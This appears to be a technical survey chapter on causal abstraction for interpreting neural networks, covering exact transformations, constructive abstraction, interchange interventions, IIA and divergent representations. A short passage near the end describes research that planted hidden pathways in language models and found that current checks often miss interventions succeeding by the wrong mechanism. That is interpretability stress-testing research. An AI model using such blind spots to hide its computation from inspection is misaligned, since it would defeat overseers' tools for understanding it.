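In a simulation that illustrates this, images affect 100 artificial neurons. A horizontal bar in the image produces a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar produces a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The macro-level cause has four values, one for each combination of bars, and the exact positions of the bars don't matter. "The image contains a vertical bar" is a well-defined cause of the rhythm but not of the pulse, because an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also contains a horizontal bar and with probability 0 if it does not.

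Agreement is guaranteed here, but the classes may be barely coarser than the low-level states themselves. Chalupka and colleagues add that in almost all possible systems, no coarser pair of cause and effect meets the condition. They therefore treat whether useful macro-level causes exist as an empirical question. A researcher who starts with a feature that people can understand, such as the favourability of a film review, has no reason to assume that its realizers will agree.

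### When realizers do agree

Suppose a feature of a linear system is a weighted sum of low-level variables with weights α₁, …, αₖ, and these variables affect the outcome with weights β₁, …, βₖ. All realizers produce the same outcome exactly when every βⱼ is the same multiple of αⱼ, a condition Tsao and colleagues call proportional aggregation. The sum S has weights (1, 1), which are proportional to the output weights (1, 1) of the first network but not to the weights (1, 2) of the second. The realizers of S = 4 form a line in the plane of a₁ and a₂, and Y has to stay constant along that line.

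Tsao and colleagues consider this a very strong assumption about the quantities that social scientists study. If years of education affected wages in this way, an extra year of kindergarten would have to raise wages as much as an extra year of high school.

The requirement is weaker if the high-level model also averages the effects. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a linear system with several causes and several effects, and a high-level model that contains only the average of each group. They prove that this model is exact if every cause contributes the same total amount to the effects, even if it affects some more than others. The proof covers only interventions that set a whole group of variables at once. They stress that their transformations would stop being exact if the low-level model allowed more interventions.

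Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, describe a case in which the effect determines which feature of the cause matters. One quantity influences another over time, according to linear equations with noise. For any weighted sum of the second quantity's values over time, they construct a matching weighted sum of the first quantity's values. An intervention may change the first quantity in any pattern over time, but it affects the second quantity's weighted sum only through the matching sum. They conclude that one can speak of intervening on the matching sum without specifying what happens at each moment. Other weights would not generally have this property.

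### Putting probabilities on the realizers

When the low-level interventions in a family have different high-level effects, a researcher can split the high-level variable, as cardiologists do when they track HDL and LDL separately instead of total cholesterol. She can also remove interventions from the family until the rest have the same effect. Or she can keep both the variable and the family, and assign a probability to each low-level intervention. The high-level intervention then has a definite average effect, which depends on where the probabilities come from.

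Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, ask the modeller to supply an intervention kernel, which assigns to each high-level value a probability distribution over low-level settings. They prefer this to a plain list of realizers because some are more plausible than others. In principle, one could heat a gas by giving a single molecule an extremely high velocity, but no heater works that way. For total cholesterol, the kernel could reflect the fact that doctors prescribe only a few diets, all with similar effects on HDL and LDL. The approach assumes that the modeller knows how people will implement the intervention.

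Rischel and Weichwald then measure how far the high-level model's predictions are from the results of drawing a low-level intervention from the kernel and running the low-level model. They expect a large error if the realizers have very different effects. However, their high-level models may be probabilistic, so a small error is not evidence that the realizers have the same effect. Suppose the kernel gives (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) a probability of one third each. A high-level mechanism that makes Y equal to 4, 6 or 8 with the same probabilities perfectly predicts the effect of setting S to 4, even though the realizers have different effects.

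*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) defines the effect of a high-level intervention as a weighted average of the effects of low-level interventions. Each weight is the probability of a low-level state given the high-level value, calculated with Bayes' rule from a prior over low-level states that the researcher chooses. Simoes and colleagues call these probabilities the intervention decoder. In practice they use a uniform prior, which treats all low-level states as equally likely.

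A uniform prior depends on which states the researcher includes, so it is less neutral than it may sound. In the second network, if both neurons range over the whole numbers from 0 to 4, there are five realizers of S = 4, and the average value of Y is 6. If a₂ ranges only from 0 to 2, there are three realizers and the average is 5, even though the equation for Y is the same.

Tsao and colleagues argue that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes a distribution over its components, even if nobody states it. They set out three conditions under which such a claim has the meaning that researchers usually give it:

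- The intervention cuts the components off from their usual causes.
- Every combination of components that it produces adds up to the intended total.
- Raising the total by one unit has the same average effect from any starting point.

These conditions do not determine the size of the effect. Suppose that raising S by 1 in the second network raises a₁ by d₁ and a₂ by d₂ on average, where d₁ + d₂ = 1. Y then rises by d₁ + 2d₂, which is 1 if the whole increase goes to a₁, 2 if it all goes to a₂, and 0 if a₁ rises by 2 while a₂ falls by 1. All these policies meet the three conditions, and more extreme ones can produce an effect of any size.

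Another possible source is how often each realizer occurs naturally. Xia and Bareinboim use these frequencies to build projected abstractions. In their example, two insurance companies offer two cheap plans. A claim is approved with probability 0.9 under the first plan and 0.1 under the second. Both plans have the high-level value "cheap", so the effect of choosing a cheap plan is ambiguous. At the more reputable company, 80% of the cheap plans are the first plan, so the probability of approval with a cheap plan is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the other company the proportions are reversed, and the probability is 0.26.

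In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the high-level model, the company still makes a difference after the plan is set to "cheap", because it carries information about which cheap plan the customer has. Xia and Bareinboim therefore add an arrow from the company to approval. They prove that a model built this way gives consistent answers to every high-level causal question, provided a high-level intervention means a draw from the natural frequencies. Someone who instead deliberately picks the bad plan has a 0.1 probability of approval with either company.

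Tsao and colleagues would object to letting the company influence the draw, because their first condition requires an intervention to cut the components off from their usual causes. They warn that waiting for cases in which the total has the desired value is sampling rather than intervening, and that it can make confounding look like an effect. Xia and Bareinboim's construction only partly does this, since it sets the plan by intervention and takes only the proportions from observation. The choice of probabilities still matters, because the average of 6 for Y depends on the policy for realizing S as well as on S itself, and a different policy would give a different average.

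### A condition that an experiment can fail

The definition of exact transformation turns the ambiguity objection into a test that a claim about a feature can fail. The experimenter runs the network under two interventions from the same family, applies τ to both results and compares them. In the second network, the interventions (4, 0) and (0, 4) are enough to refute the claim that setting S to 4 has a single effect on Y.

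Xia and Bareinboim point out that the condition is hard to verify in most applications because researchers rarely know the true low-level model. Interpretability researchers do know it, since the network itself is the low-level model, and they can set any neuron to any value. Even so, agreement is easier to refute than to establish. Neurons take real values, so a feature usually has infinitely many realizers, and researchers cannot test them all. If the path from the feature to the output is linear, a researcher can determine from the weights whether the realizers agree. Otherwise, she needs a mathematical argument about the network or a sample of realizers that she has reason to think is representative.

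A narrower family of low-level interventions also makes the test easier to pass, and different narrow families can make different high-level models exact for the same network. Suppose that a researcher studying the second network counts only interventions that change a₁ and fix a₂ at 0. Each value of S then has a single realizer, so no two realizers of the same value can produce different outputs, and the high-level model Y = S is exact. If the family instead contains only interventions that change a₂ and fix a₁ at 0, Y = 2S is exact. If it contains only interventions that divide the total equally between the neurons, Y = 1.5S is exact.

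The problem raised by the side-effect objection can go unnoticed in the same way. In the earlier network with f = h₁ − h₂ and y = h₁ + h₂, an experimenter who varies h₁ but keeps h₂ fixed at 1 will always find that y = f + 2, although y depends only on the sum. Adding the realizer (2, 0) to the family would expose the mistake, but the equation doesn't require her to add it.

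## How the abstraction map decides which interventions count

The researcher chooses ω as well as τ, so three incompatible models (Y = S, Y = 2S and Y = 1.5S) could all be exact transformations of the same network. Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the definition of exact transformation is too permissive, and they remove most of the researcher's freedom by deriving ω from τ.

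### Different models that transform into each other

Their argument relies on pairs of models that are clearly different but count as exact transformations of each other. In one pair, models A and B each have two binary variables, X₁ and X₂. X₁ causes X₂ in A, where X₂ copies X₁, but not in B, where the two variables depend on separate background conditions.

Let τ leave every state unchanged. Suppose the researcher considers only interventions that set X₁ in A and, in B, only those that set X₁ and X₂ to the same value. Let ω map "set X₁ to 1" in A to "set X₁ and X₂ to 1" in B. Both variables then end up at 1 in both models, so the equation holds. It also holds in the other direction, so each model is an abstraction of the other.

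Beckers and Halpern accept that the two models work the same way under these interventions, but they object that ω does not fit τ. According to τ, X₁ in A is the same variable as X₁ in B, yet ω turns an intervention on X₁ into an intervention on both variables. The extra intervention sets X₂ in B to the value that X₂'s mechanism gives it in A, which hides the only difference between the models.

Two other loopholes have simpler remedies. The original definition compares probability distributions, so if the background conditions are certain to take one value and there are no interventions, any two models are exact transformations of each other for a suitable τ. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the equation to hold for every distribution over the background conditions. A high-level model could also include a switch that is on in every state τ produces, and arbitrary mechanisms that apply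 only when the switch is off, making it more detailed than the model it is meant to summarise. To prevent this, they require τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state corresponds to at least one low-level state.

### Deriving ω from τ

A low-level intervention fixes some variables and leaves the others free. The abstraction map τ takes each complete low-level state that agrees with the fixed values to a high-level state, whether or not the model would actually compute that low-level state. If the resulting high-level states are exactly those that agree with some high-level intervention, the low-level intervention counts as that one. Otherwise it has no high-level counterpart, and ω is undefined for it.

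In symbols, let Rst(x) be the set of complete states in which the variables X have the values x. Then "set X to x" counts as "set Y to y" if

τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

At most one high-level intervention can satisfy this condition, so the choice of τ determines ω.

For example, let a₁ and a₂ be whole numbers from 0 to 4, so that S = a₁ + a₂ ranges from 0 to 8. The high-level model again contains only S and the output.

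| Low-level intervention | Values of S it allows | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 8 | No intervention |
| Set a₁ to 4 | 4 to 8 | Undefined |
| Set a₂ to 1 | 1 to 5 | Undefined |
| Set (a₁, a₂) to (4, 0) | 4 | Set S to 4 |
| Set (a₁, a₂) to (2, 2) | 4 | Set S to 4 |

Setting a₁ to 4 rules out some values of S but doesn't fix S to one value. A high-level intervention can only set S to a particular value or leave it alone, so it cannot require S to be at least 4.

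Beckers and Halpern give a similar example with 99 voters in three groups of 33. Their high-level model contains each group's number of yes votes, the advertisements a campaign runs, and which side wins. Making the third voter vote yes has no counterpart in this model, because that voter's group could still have anywhere from 1 to 33 yes votes. Fixing all 33 votes in the group does have a counterpart. Similarly, if a feature summarises many neurons, patching one of them is a valid experiment on the network, but the high-level model doesn't predict the result.

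The rule also distinguishes models A and B. Since τ maps each state to itself, "set X₁ to 1" in A must map to "set X₁ to 1" in B. This intervention makes X₂ equal 1 in A but doesn't affect X₂ in B, where it may be 0.

If a₁ and a₂ can be any real numbers, setting a₁ to 4 still allows every value of S, because a₂ could make up any difference. Under the rule, this therefore counts as no intervention. But if both neurons start at 0, setting a₁ to 4 raises S to 4, while S stays at 0 in the high-level model without an intervention. The equation fails unless the researcher excludes such interventions. Beckers and Halpern miss this in an example about averages of real-valued variables, where they say that ω is defined only for interventions on whole groups.

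The rule fixes a unique ω only if the high-level interventions are hard. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends it to soft interventions, which replace a mechanism with another that need not be constant. In the paper's example, the low-level model multiplies two whole numbers, and the high-level model records only whether each number is even. Doubling the second number always makes it even, so this soft intervention counts as the hard high-level intervention that sets "the second number is even" to True.

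When high-level interventions can also be soft, a low-level intervention may match more than one of them. Suppose background conditions never make both numbers odd, and someone replaces the product with the sum. This could count as "make the result even if the numbers have the same parity" or as "make the result even if both numbers are even", because the two differ only when both numbers are odd. Massidda and colleagues restore uniqueness by requiring the models to agree even on combinations of values that never arise.

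### Interventions that the researcher may leave out

A high-level model is a τ-abstraction of a low-level model if τ is surjective, τ determines ω by the rule, and the equation holds for every allowed intervention under all background conditions. The researcher still chooses which interventions to allow. In the network with Y = a₁ + 2a₂, she must now count setting the neurons to (0, 4) as setting S to 4, but she can exclude this intervention from the allowed set. If she allows only interventions that fix a₂ at 0, the model Y = S is still a τ-abstraction.

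Strong abstraction closes this gap. It requires every high-level intervention to correspond to at least one low-level intervention, and the researcher must allow every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart. She then has to include both (4, 0) and (0, 4), whose outputs differ, so Y = S fails.

Beckers and Halpern think that strong abstraction is too strict for some applications. They describe an object with a velocity v, a height h and a mass m, none of which affects the others. The high-level model contains the object's kinetic energy K = ½mv² and potential energy P = 9.81mh, neither of which affects the other. If v, h and m all start at 1, then K = 0.5 and P = 9.81.

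Setting the mass to 2 still allows every combination of kinetic energy K and potential energy P, since the velocity v and height h could take any values, so it counts as no intervention on the energies. But if v and h stay at 1, setting the mass to 2 doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern therefore disallow interventions on the mass alone and keep only those that fix the mass, v and h, which set K and P together.

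The high-level model consequently has no allowed intervention on K alone. To see why, suppose someone tries to set K to 2 without affecting P:

- Setting v to 2 produces the right energies for this object, but it counts as no intervention, because K could still take any value if the mass were different.
- Setting v to 2 and m to 1 counts as setting K to 2. It leaves P unchanged here, but it would change P for an object that started with a different mass.
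- Setting v to 1 and m to 4 also counts as setting K to 2, but it raises P from 9.81 to 39.24.

In the high-level model, setting K to 2 never changes P, so the equation fails. This is the side-effect problem again, because the change also affects P through the shared mass. A τ-abstraction allows only the joint intervention on K and P, so it does not cover setting K alone.

In another of their examples, the high-level variables constrain each other logically. A picture has 100 × 100 pixels, and the high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the count for the left half must be at least 2,500. No low-level intervention sets the upper count to 5,000 while leaving the left count free to take any value, although some interventions set both counts together. Replacing the two variables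 with a single count of the black pixels in the combined area gives a strong abstraction.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) give an example from physics in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. The ideal gas law relates temperature, pressure and volume, so it is unclear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding the other two constant.

### Cells, cell maps and ignored variables

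In the energy and pixel examples, two high-level variables depend on the same low-level variable. Constructive abstraction rules this out. Beckers and Halpern define it as a strong abstraction in which τ has a particular form:

- The researcher divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, called cells, with one cell for each high-level variable.
- Each cell has its own map, which computes the high-level variable's value from the values in that cell and nothing else.
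- A further cell, which may be empty, holds the low-level variables that she ignores.

In the voting example, the 33 votes in each group form a cell, and the map adds them up. In a simplified climate example from Beckers and colleagues, wind speeds across the equatorial Pacific form one cell and sea surface temperatures form another. Many wind patterns correspond to the same value of the high-level wind variable, and setting the winds to any of them counts as the same high-level intervention.

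Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. They also conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions.

Geiger and colleagues define constructive abstraction directly through the cells, and call the cells together with their maps an alignment. A low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart only if it fixes every variable in one or more cells and nothing in the ignored cell. The cell maps then give the high-level values. Setting a₁ alone fixes only part of a cell, so it has no high-level counterpart, which avoids the complication with real-valued neurons. Their cell maps may also be partial, meaning some settings of a cell have no high-level value.

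### Three operations on a network that computes a maximum

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment is a combination of three operations. Marginalization removes the ignored variables. Variable merge combines the variables in each remaining cell into a single variable whose value is the list of all their values. Value merge then treats some of these lists as the same value.

They illustrate the operations with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, X₁ and X₂. It has three intermediate neurons:

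- Y₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂)
- Y₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)
- Y₃ = ReLU(X₁ + X₂)

The output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). For inputs of 1 and 2, the neurons take the values 0, 1 and 3, and the output is 2. The network outputs the larger input because Y₁ + Y₂ is the distance between the two inputs and Y₃ is their sum, which together make twice the larger input.

| Model | Intermediate variables | Mechanism of the output Z |
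|---|---|---|
| Original network | Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) |
| After marginalization | Y₁, Y₂ | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + X₁ + X₂) |
| After variable merge | Y* = (Y₁, Y₂) | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + X₁ + X₂), with Y₁ and Y₂ read from Y* |
| After value merge | Y* = 1 if Y₁ > 0, otherwise 0 | X₁ if Y* = 1, X₂ if Y* = 0 |

The last model is easy to understand. It checks whether the first number is larger and outputs the winner. (The paper prints the condition as Y₁ ≥ 0, but a ReLU output always satisfies that.)

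Geiger and colleagues present each model as a constructive abstraction of the one before it. For the value merge, this is true only if nobody intervenes on Y*. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and an experimenter sets (Y₁, Y₂) to (2, 0), which counts as setting Y* to 1. The high-level model then outputs X₁, which is 1, but the network outputs ½(2 + 0 + 3) = 2.5. No other setting of (Y₁, Y₂) that counts as Y* = 1 makes the outputs match, because with these inputs the network outputs ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + 3), which is at least 1.5 since activations cannot be negative. The high-level model gives the right answer for every input but is wrong about how the network computes it, because the network never selects one of the two numbers.

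Variable merge cannot cause this kind of failure because it keeps all the detail, so each value of the merged variable has exactly one realizer. Value merge gives a high-level value several realizers, which must satisfy the agreement condition. Here the realizers do not even agree with each other, since setting (Y₁, Y₂) to (1, 0) gives an output of 2 instead of 2.5.

Marginalization carries a different risk, because an ignored variable may still affect the output. Setting the ignored variable Y₃ to 7 when the inputs are 1 and 2 changes the network's output from 2 to 4. This change does not count against the abstraction, because ω is undefined for interventions on ignored variables. No experiment on a neuron in the ignored cell can therefore count against the high-level model.

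### What cells do about fat-handedness

Constructive abstraction answers the realizer objection by definition. The neurons that realize a feature make up its cell, and setting the feature means fixing that cell, so a change in the cell is not a side effect on another variable. Under Woodward's amended definition, an experimenter can change h₁ alone and count it as an intervention on h₁ + h₂, but constructive abstraction requires her to fix the whole cell.

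Separate cells also help answer the side-effect objection, because fixing one cell leaves the mechanisms of all the others intact. A second high-level variable can then change only if the network transmits the change. If the high-level model has no corresponding causal path, the equation fails and the researcher has to revise the model. Kinetic and potential energy cannot both be variables in a constructive abstraction, because both cells would have to include the mass.

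Both results depend on how the researcher groups variables into cells. If she replaces potential energy with the object's height in the high-level model, velocity and mass form the cell for K, and height has its own cell. This is a constructive abstraction by Geiger and colleagues' definition, and setting K no longer disturbs any other high-level variable. Setting v to 1 and m to 4 still quadruples the object's potential energy, but the same physical intervention now counts as clean because the model has no variable for potential energy. If she added a variable that depends on potential energy, such as the depth of the dent the object makes when it falls, different ways of setting K to 2 would produce different dents, and the hidden side effect would show up as a violation of the agreement condition.

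The same reasoning applies to the network with f = h₁ − h₂, g = h₁ + h₂ and y = g. If h₁ and h₂ form the cell for f, an experimenter can no longer leave out the realizer (2, 0), which refutes the claim that f determines the output.

But no choice of cells lets f and g both be high-level variables, since each depends on both neurons. Moving the neurons from (1, 1) to (2, 0) changes f without changing g, but the rule does not count this as an intervention on f alone. Fixing both neurons determines both f and g, and fixing just one leaves f and g dependent on each other, which matches no high-level intervention. Geiger and colleagues consider features spread over shared neurons typical in mechanistic interpretability, so they allow an invertible change of coordinates before the researcher chooses the cells.

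### Translating interventions up and down

So far, ω has translated upward, from a specific setting of low-level variables to a high-level intervention. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, argue that constructive abstraction is more fundamentally a downward translation. They separate choosing which variables to set from choosing their values. The high-level intervention "set S", with no value specified, translates to "set every low-level variable in S's cell". In the voting example, "set the first group's total" becomes "set the votes of voters 1 to 33".

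A constructive abstraction is provably equivalent to a downward translation of this kind under which the two models always agree. The usual ω follows from this translation once the values are specified. Fixing the cell for S at s counts as setting S to τ(s). In general, an exact transformation relates only specific interventions and does not need to assign each high-level variable its own cell of low-level variables.

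Lorenz and Tull also define mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level mechanism corresponds to a particular arrangement of low-level mechanisms. This is stricter than ordinary constructive abstraction, which compares only the results of interventions. They show that whether a constructive abstraction meets the stricter standard depends on how the researcher divides the low-level variables into cells.

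An intervention on a high-level variable determines which low-level variables to fix, but does not uniquely determine their values. A researcher who wants to set S to 4 can tell from the cells that she has to fix a₁ and a₂, but not which of the value pairs that realize S = 4 to use.

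## Interchange interventions: setting a variable to a value another input produces

An interchange intervention settles which realizer to use by taking it from another run of the network. To set S to 4, a researcher picks a second input for which S should be 4 and copies whatever values a₁ and a₂ take on it. The earlier patch that tested whether an adding network stores x + y worked this way. The full procedure has five steps:

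1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the network on the source and record the activations in the variable's cell.
3. Run the network on the base, overwrite the cell with the recorded activations, and let all later neurons compute as usual.
4. Compute the variable's value for the source in the high-level model, then run that model on the base with the variable fixed at this value.
5. Compare the two outputs.

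She can also set several variables at once, each from its own source.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to test. The argument for copying activations from a source input is that this input and the high-level model together determine what the activations are supposed to mean.

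If the numbers in the adding network run from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. Geiger and colleagues require the outputs to match for every pair before concluding that location L₁ plays the role of x + y. The activations at L₁ may also carry information about z, which a probe could read. But if the outputs still match whenever the source has a different z, the network does not use that information from L₁.

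### Which activations receive a high-level value

A researcher who uses interchange interventions only has to specify the cells and the maps for the input variables. Geiger and colleagues show that these determine the maps for the other cells. If an input produces certain activations in the cell for S, the map for that cell assigns them the value that the high-level model computes for S on that input. The map assigns no value to activations that no input produces, so ω is undefined for interventions that use them.

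Using only values that inputs produce makes each intervention family smaller. Earlier, a researcher studying the network with Y = a₁ + 2a₂ could make the model Y = S exact by excluding (0, 4), which gives a different Y from (4, 0). With interchange interventions, the researcher must include (0, 4) if any input produces it, so the model is exact only if every input leaves a₂ at 0.

She still chooses the set of inputs, and a larger set may bring the disagreement back. Part of the choice has therefore moved from ω to the inputs. This is an improvement because a critic can propose a new input and run it, but has no such test for which realizers ought to count.

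The construction fails if, for example, the cell for S contains only a₁ and two inputs produce (4, 0) and (4, 1). The cell map would have to assign both S = 4 and S = 5 to a₁ = 4, but it can assign only one value, so the abstraction does not hold.

### A hand-built network that passes every test

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of shapes, each shape a pentagon, a square or a triangle. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one matches. The high-level model computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁), whether the second pair matches (Y₂), and whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal (Z).

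In the network they built to carry out this algorithm, two input neurons encode each shape. A pentagon is (0.012, −0.301), a square is (−0.812, 0.456) and a triangle is (0.682, 0.333). The first hidden layer compares the shapes within each pair. As Stanford NLP's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a notebook that accompanies the example, explains, the network uses ReLU to compute absolute differences. The cells are:

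| High-level variable | Low-level cell |
|---|---|
| Each of the four shapes | Its two input neurons |
| Y₁ | First four neurons of the first hidden layer |
| Y₂ | Last four neurons of the first hidden layer |
| Z | The two output neurons |
| None (ignored) | All other neurons |

If a pair matches, all the differences are zero, so the four neurons in its cell are all 0. A pentagon followed by a triangle sets two of the neurons to 0 and the other two to 0.670 and 0.634. Each of the six ordered pairs of different shapes produces its own pattern, so Y₁ = True has one realizer and Y₁ = False has six. Any other setting of the four neurons, such as all of them at 1, has no high-level value.

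In one aligned intervention, the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Only the first pair matches in the base and only the second in the source, so the network outputs False for both without intervention. The experimenter copies the cell for Y₂ from the source into the base run. All eight neurons of the first hidden layer are now 0, and the network outputs True, so it cannot be reproducing its output for either input. The high-level model also outputs True, because Y₁ is True in the base and Y₂ is True in the source.

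The full test covers all 3⁴ = 81 inputs without an intervention, 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base and one source for setting either Y₁ or Y₂, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for setting both. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the equation for exact transformation holds in every case.

These interventions succeed because they only put the first hidden layer into states that some input produces without intervention. Each cell has seven natural patterns, so the interventions can produce only 7 × 7 = 49 states. The state with eight zeros, for example, is what the network computes for (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Later neurons depend only on this layer, so the patched network gives the same output as the unpatched network does for the input that produces the same state, and the unpatched network is correct on every input.

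### What an average can hide

Trained networks seldom pass every test, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Geiger and colleagues present IIA as a graded version of exact transformation. Such a version needs a score for the similarity of two high-level states, a probability distribution over low-level interventions, and a statistic to summarise the scores. For IIA, the score is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the mean. Unlike exact transformation, IIA does not compare the intermediate variables. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is the share of inputs on which the two models agree.

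Some interventions succeed even if the copied neurons have no effect on the output. In the hierarchical equality task, a random base and source have the same value of Y₁ with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9. When the values match, the high-level model predicts no change, so patching such neurons would still score about 56%.

An average can also hide the fact that realizers have different effects. For example, a network could take a number from 0 to 9, written as a digit or a word, and output that number by computing a − c, where a and c are the values of its two hidden neurons.

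| Input | a | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The word "four" | 14 | 10 | 4 |

If a researcher proposes that a alone encodes the number, S, the induced cell map assigns S = 4 to both a = 4 and a = 14. When the base input is a digit, copying in a = 4 gives an output of 4, but copying in a = 14 gives 14. The abstraction is not exact, because two interventions in the same family give different outputs.

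If 90% of the inputs are digits, a random base and source have the same format with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An intervention succeeds exactly when the formats match, so IIA is 82%. The same network and hypothesis would have an IIA of 50% if half the inputs were words and 100% if none were. Beckers and colleagues take the largest error over all interventions instead of an average. Here that error is 10 as long as the inputs include both formats, however rare one of them is.

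The researcher could also repair the abstraction by putting both neurons in the cell. The family for S = 4 would then contain (4, 0) and (14, 10), which both give an output of 4. The low score came from her choice of cell, not from a mistake in the network. IIA can also be misleadingly high, since a flexible enough alignment map can produce a high score even in an untrained network.

### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

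When the experimenter copies a = 14 into a run on a digit, the hidden state becomes (14, 0). Some inputs produce a = 14 and others produce c = 0, but no input produces both. The induced cell map does not exclude this intervention, because it treats each cell separately.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such states divergent and proves that they are hard to avoid. If experimenters may copy any set of neurons between any two natural states, every result is natural only if the natural states form a Cartesian product, meaning that the values each neuron can take occur in every combination. Natural states that fill a disc of radius r fail this condition, because copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. In the hierarchical equality network, the natural states form a product of the two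 cells, so copying whole cells always produces a natural state.

In the paper's experiments, three common methods produced divergence in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and interchange interventions along learned directions. The measure was the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For each method, the altered states were further from natural states than two comparable sets of natural states were from each other.

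Whether divergence invalidates an experiment depends on the claim being tested. Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. In the digit-and-word network, changing (4, 0) to (54, 50) gives a state that no input produces, but a − c is still 4. The same change could mislead someone studying what a contributes on its own.

Divergence is pernicious if it produces the expected output by a route that the network does not normally use, which the paper calls a hidden pathway. One of its examples is a layer that classifies inputs by the sign of y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄. On natural inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and the class depends only on h₃ and h₄. Let the base state be (1, 1, 1, 1), where y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1), where y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The class changes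 to that of the source, which seems to confirm that h₂ carries the class. The paper acknowledges that exact cancellation is unlikely in a real network, but a less contrived way to get the same result is a patch that activates a neuron that is inactive on every natural input, which can then flip the decision.

A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In another small circuit, a patched state leads to class A when a context variable is below 0.75 and to class C when it is higher, but no natural state leads to class C while the variable is below 1. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would see class A every time and record a success.

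Using separate cells does not resolve this form of the side-effect objection. Copying h₂ overwrites only its own cell, and it affects the class only because two cells that match on every natural input no longer match.

### Can researchers detect or prevent the harmful cases?

The remedy in *Addressing divergent representations* applies when researchers use training to choose which directions to copy. It adds a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss, which pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended high-level values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On a synthetic task with ten classes, a version that penalises only the directions matched to high-level variables reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The directions found by this version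 also worked better on classes left out of training.

The penalty discourages all divergence, even when it is harmless, and a patched state close to the natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that distance from the natural states is a poor predictor of which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

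They then tested how well various measures separated these wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two measures of a patched state's distance from natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46 when the task was to choose "he" or "she", and at most 0.62 on any task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones were, possibly because a small change to the state can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

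A test of the later layers did better. Liu and Chen kept each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, as in the state (14, 0), the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

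In the original models, which had no planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. On planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of the cases that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that did not. The low rate in the original models is therefore evidence only against hidden pathways that push neurons out of range. There is not yet a reliable test for unnatural combinations of individually ordinary activations.

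### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret even if divergence is harmless. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis that passes 70% of its tests is mostly right or completely misleading. Some early studies looked for the largest set of inputs on which every interchange intervention succeeds, but a single failure disqualified a set.

Pîslar and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4 they could locate each number separately, and at layer 11 they could locate only the total. Between those layers, hypotheses such as "the network has added the first two numbers" were partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so they assign different inputs to different high-level models. They assign inputs that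 fit none of these to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer and which doesn't specify how the network reached it.

The faithfulness of a combined hypothesis is its IIA, and its strength is the share of inputs that the trivial model does not cover. To find a good assignment, Pîslar and colleagues draw a graph for each high-level model, with inputs as points. The link between two inputs has a weight of 0, ½ or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of the possible interchanges succeed. An algorithm starts with the best-connected inputs and adds more as long as the average weight stays above a chosen threshold.

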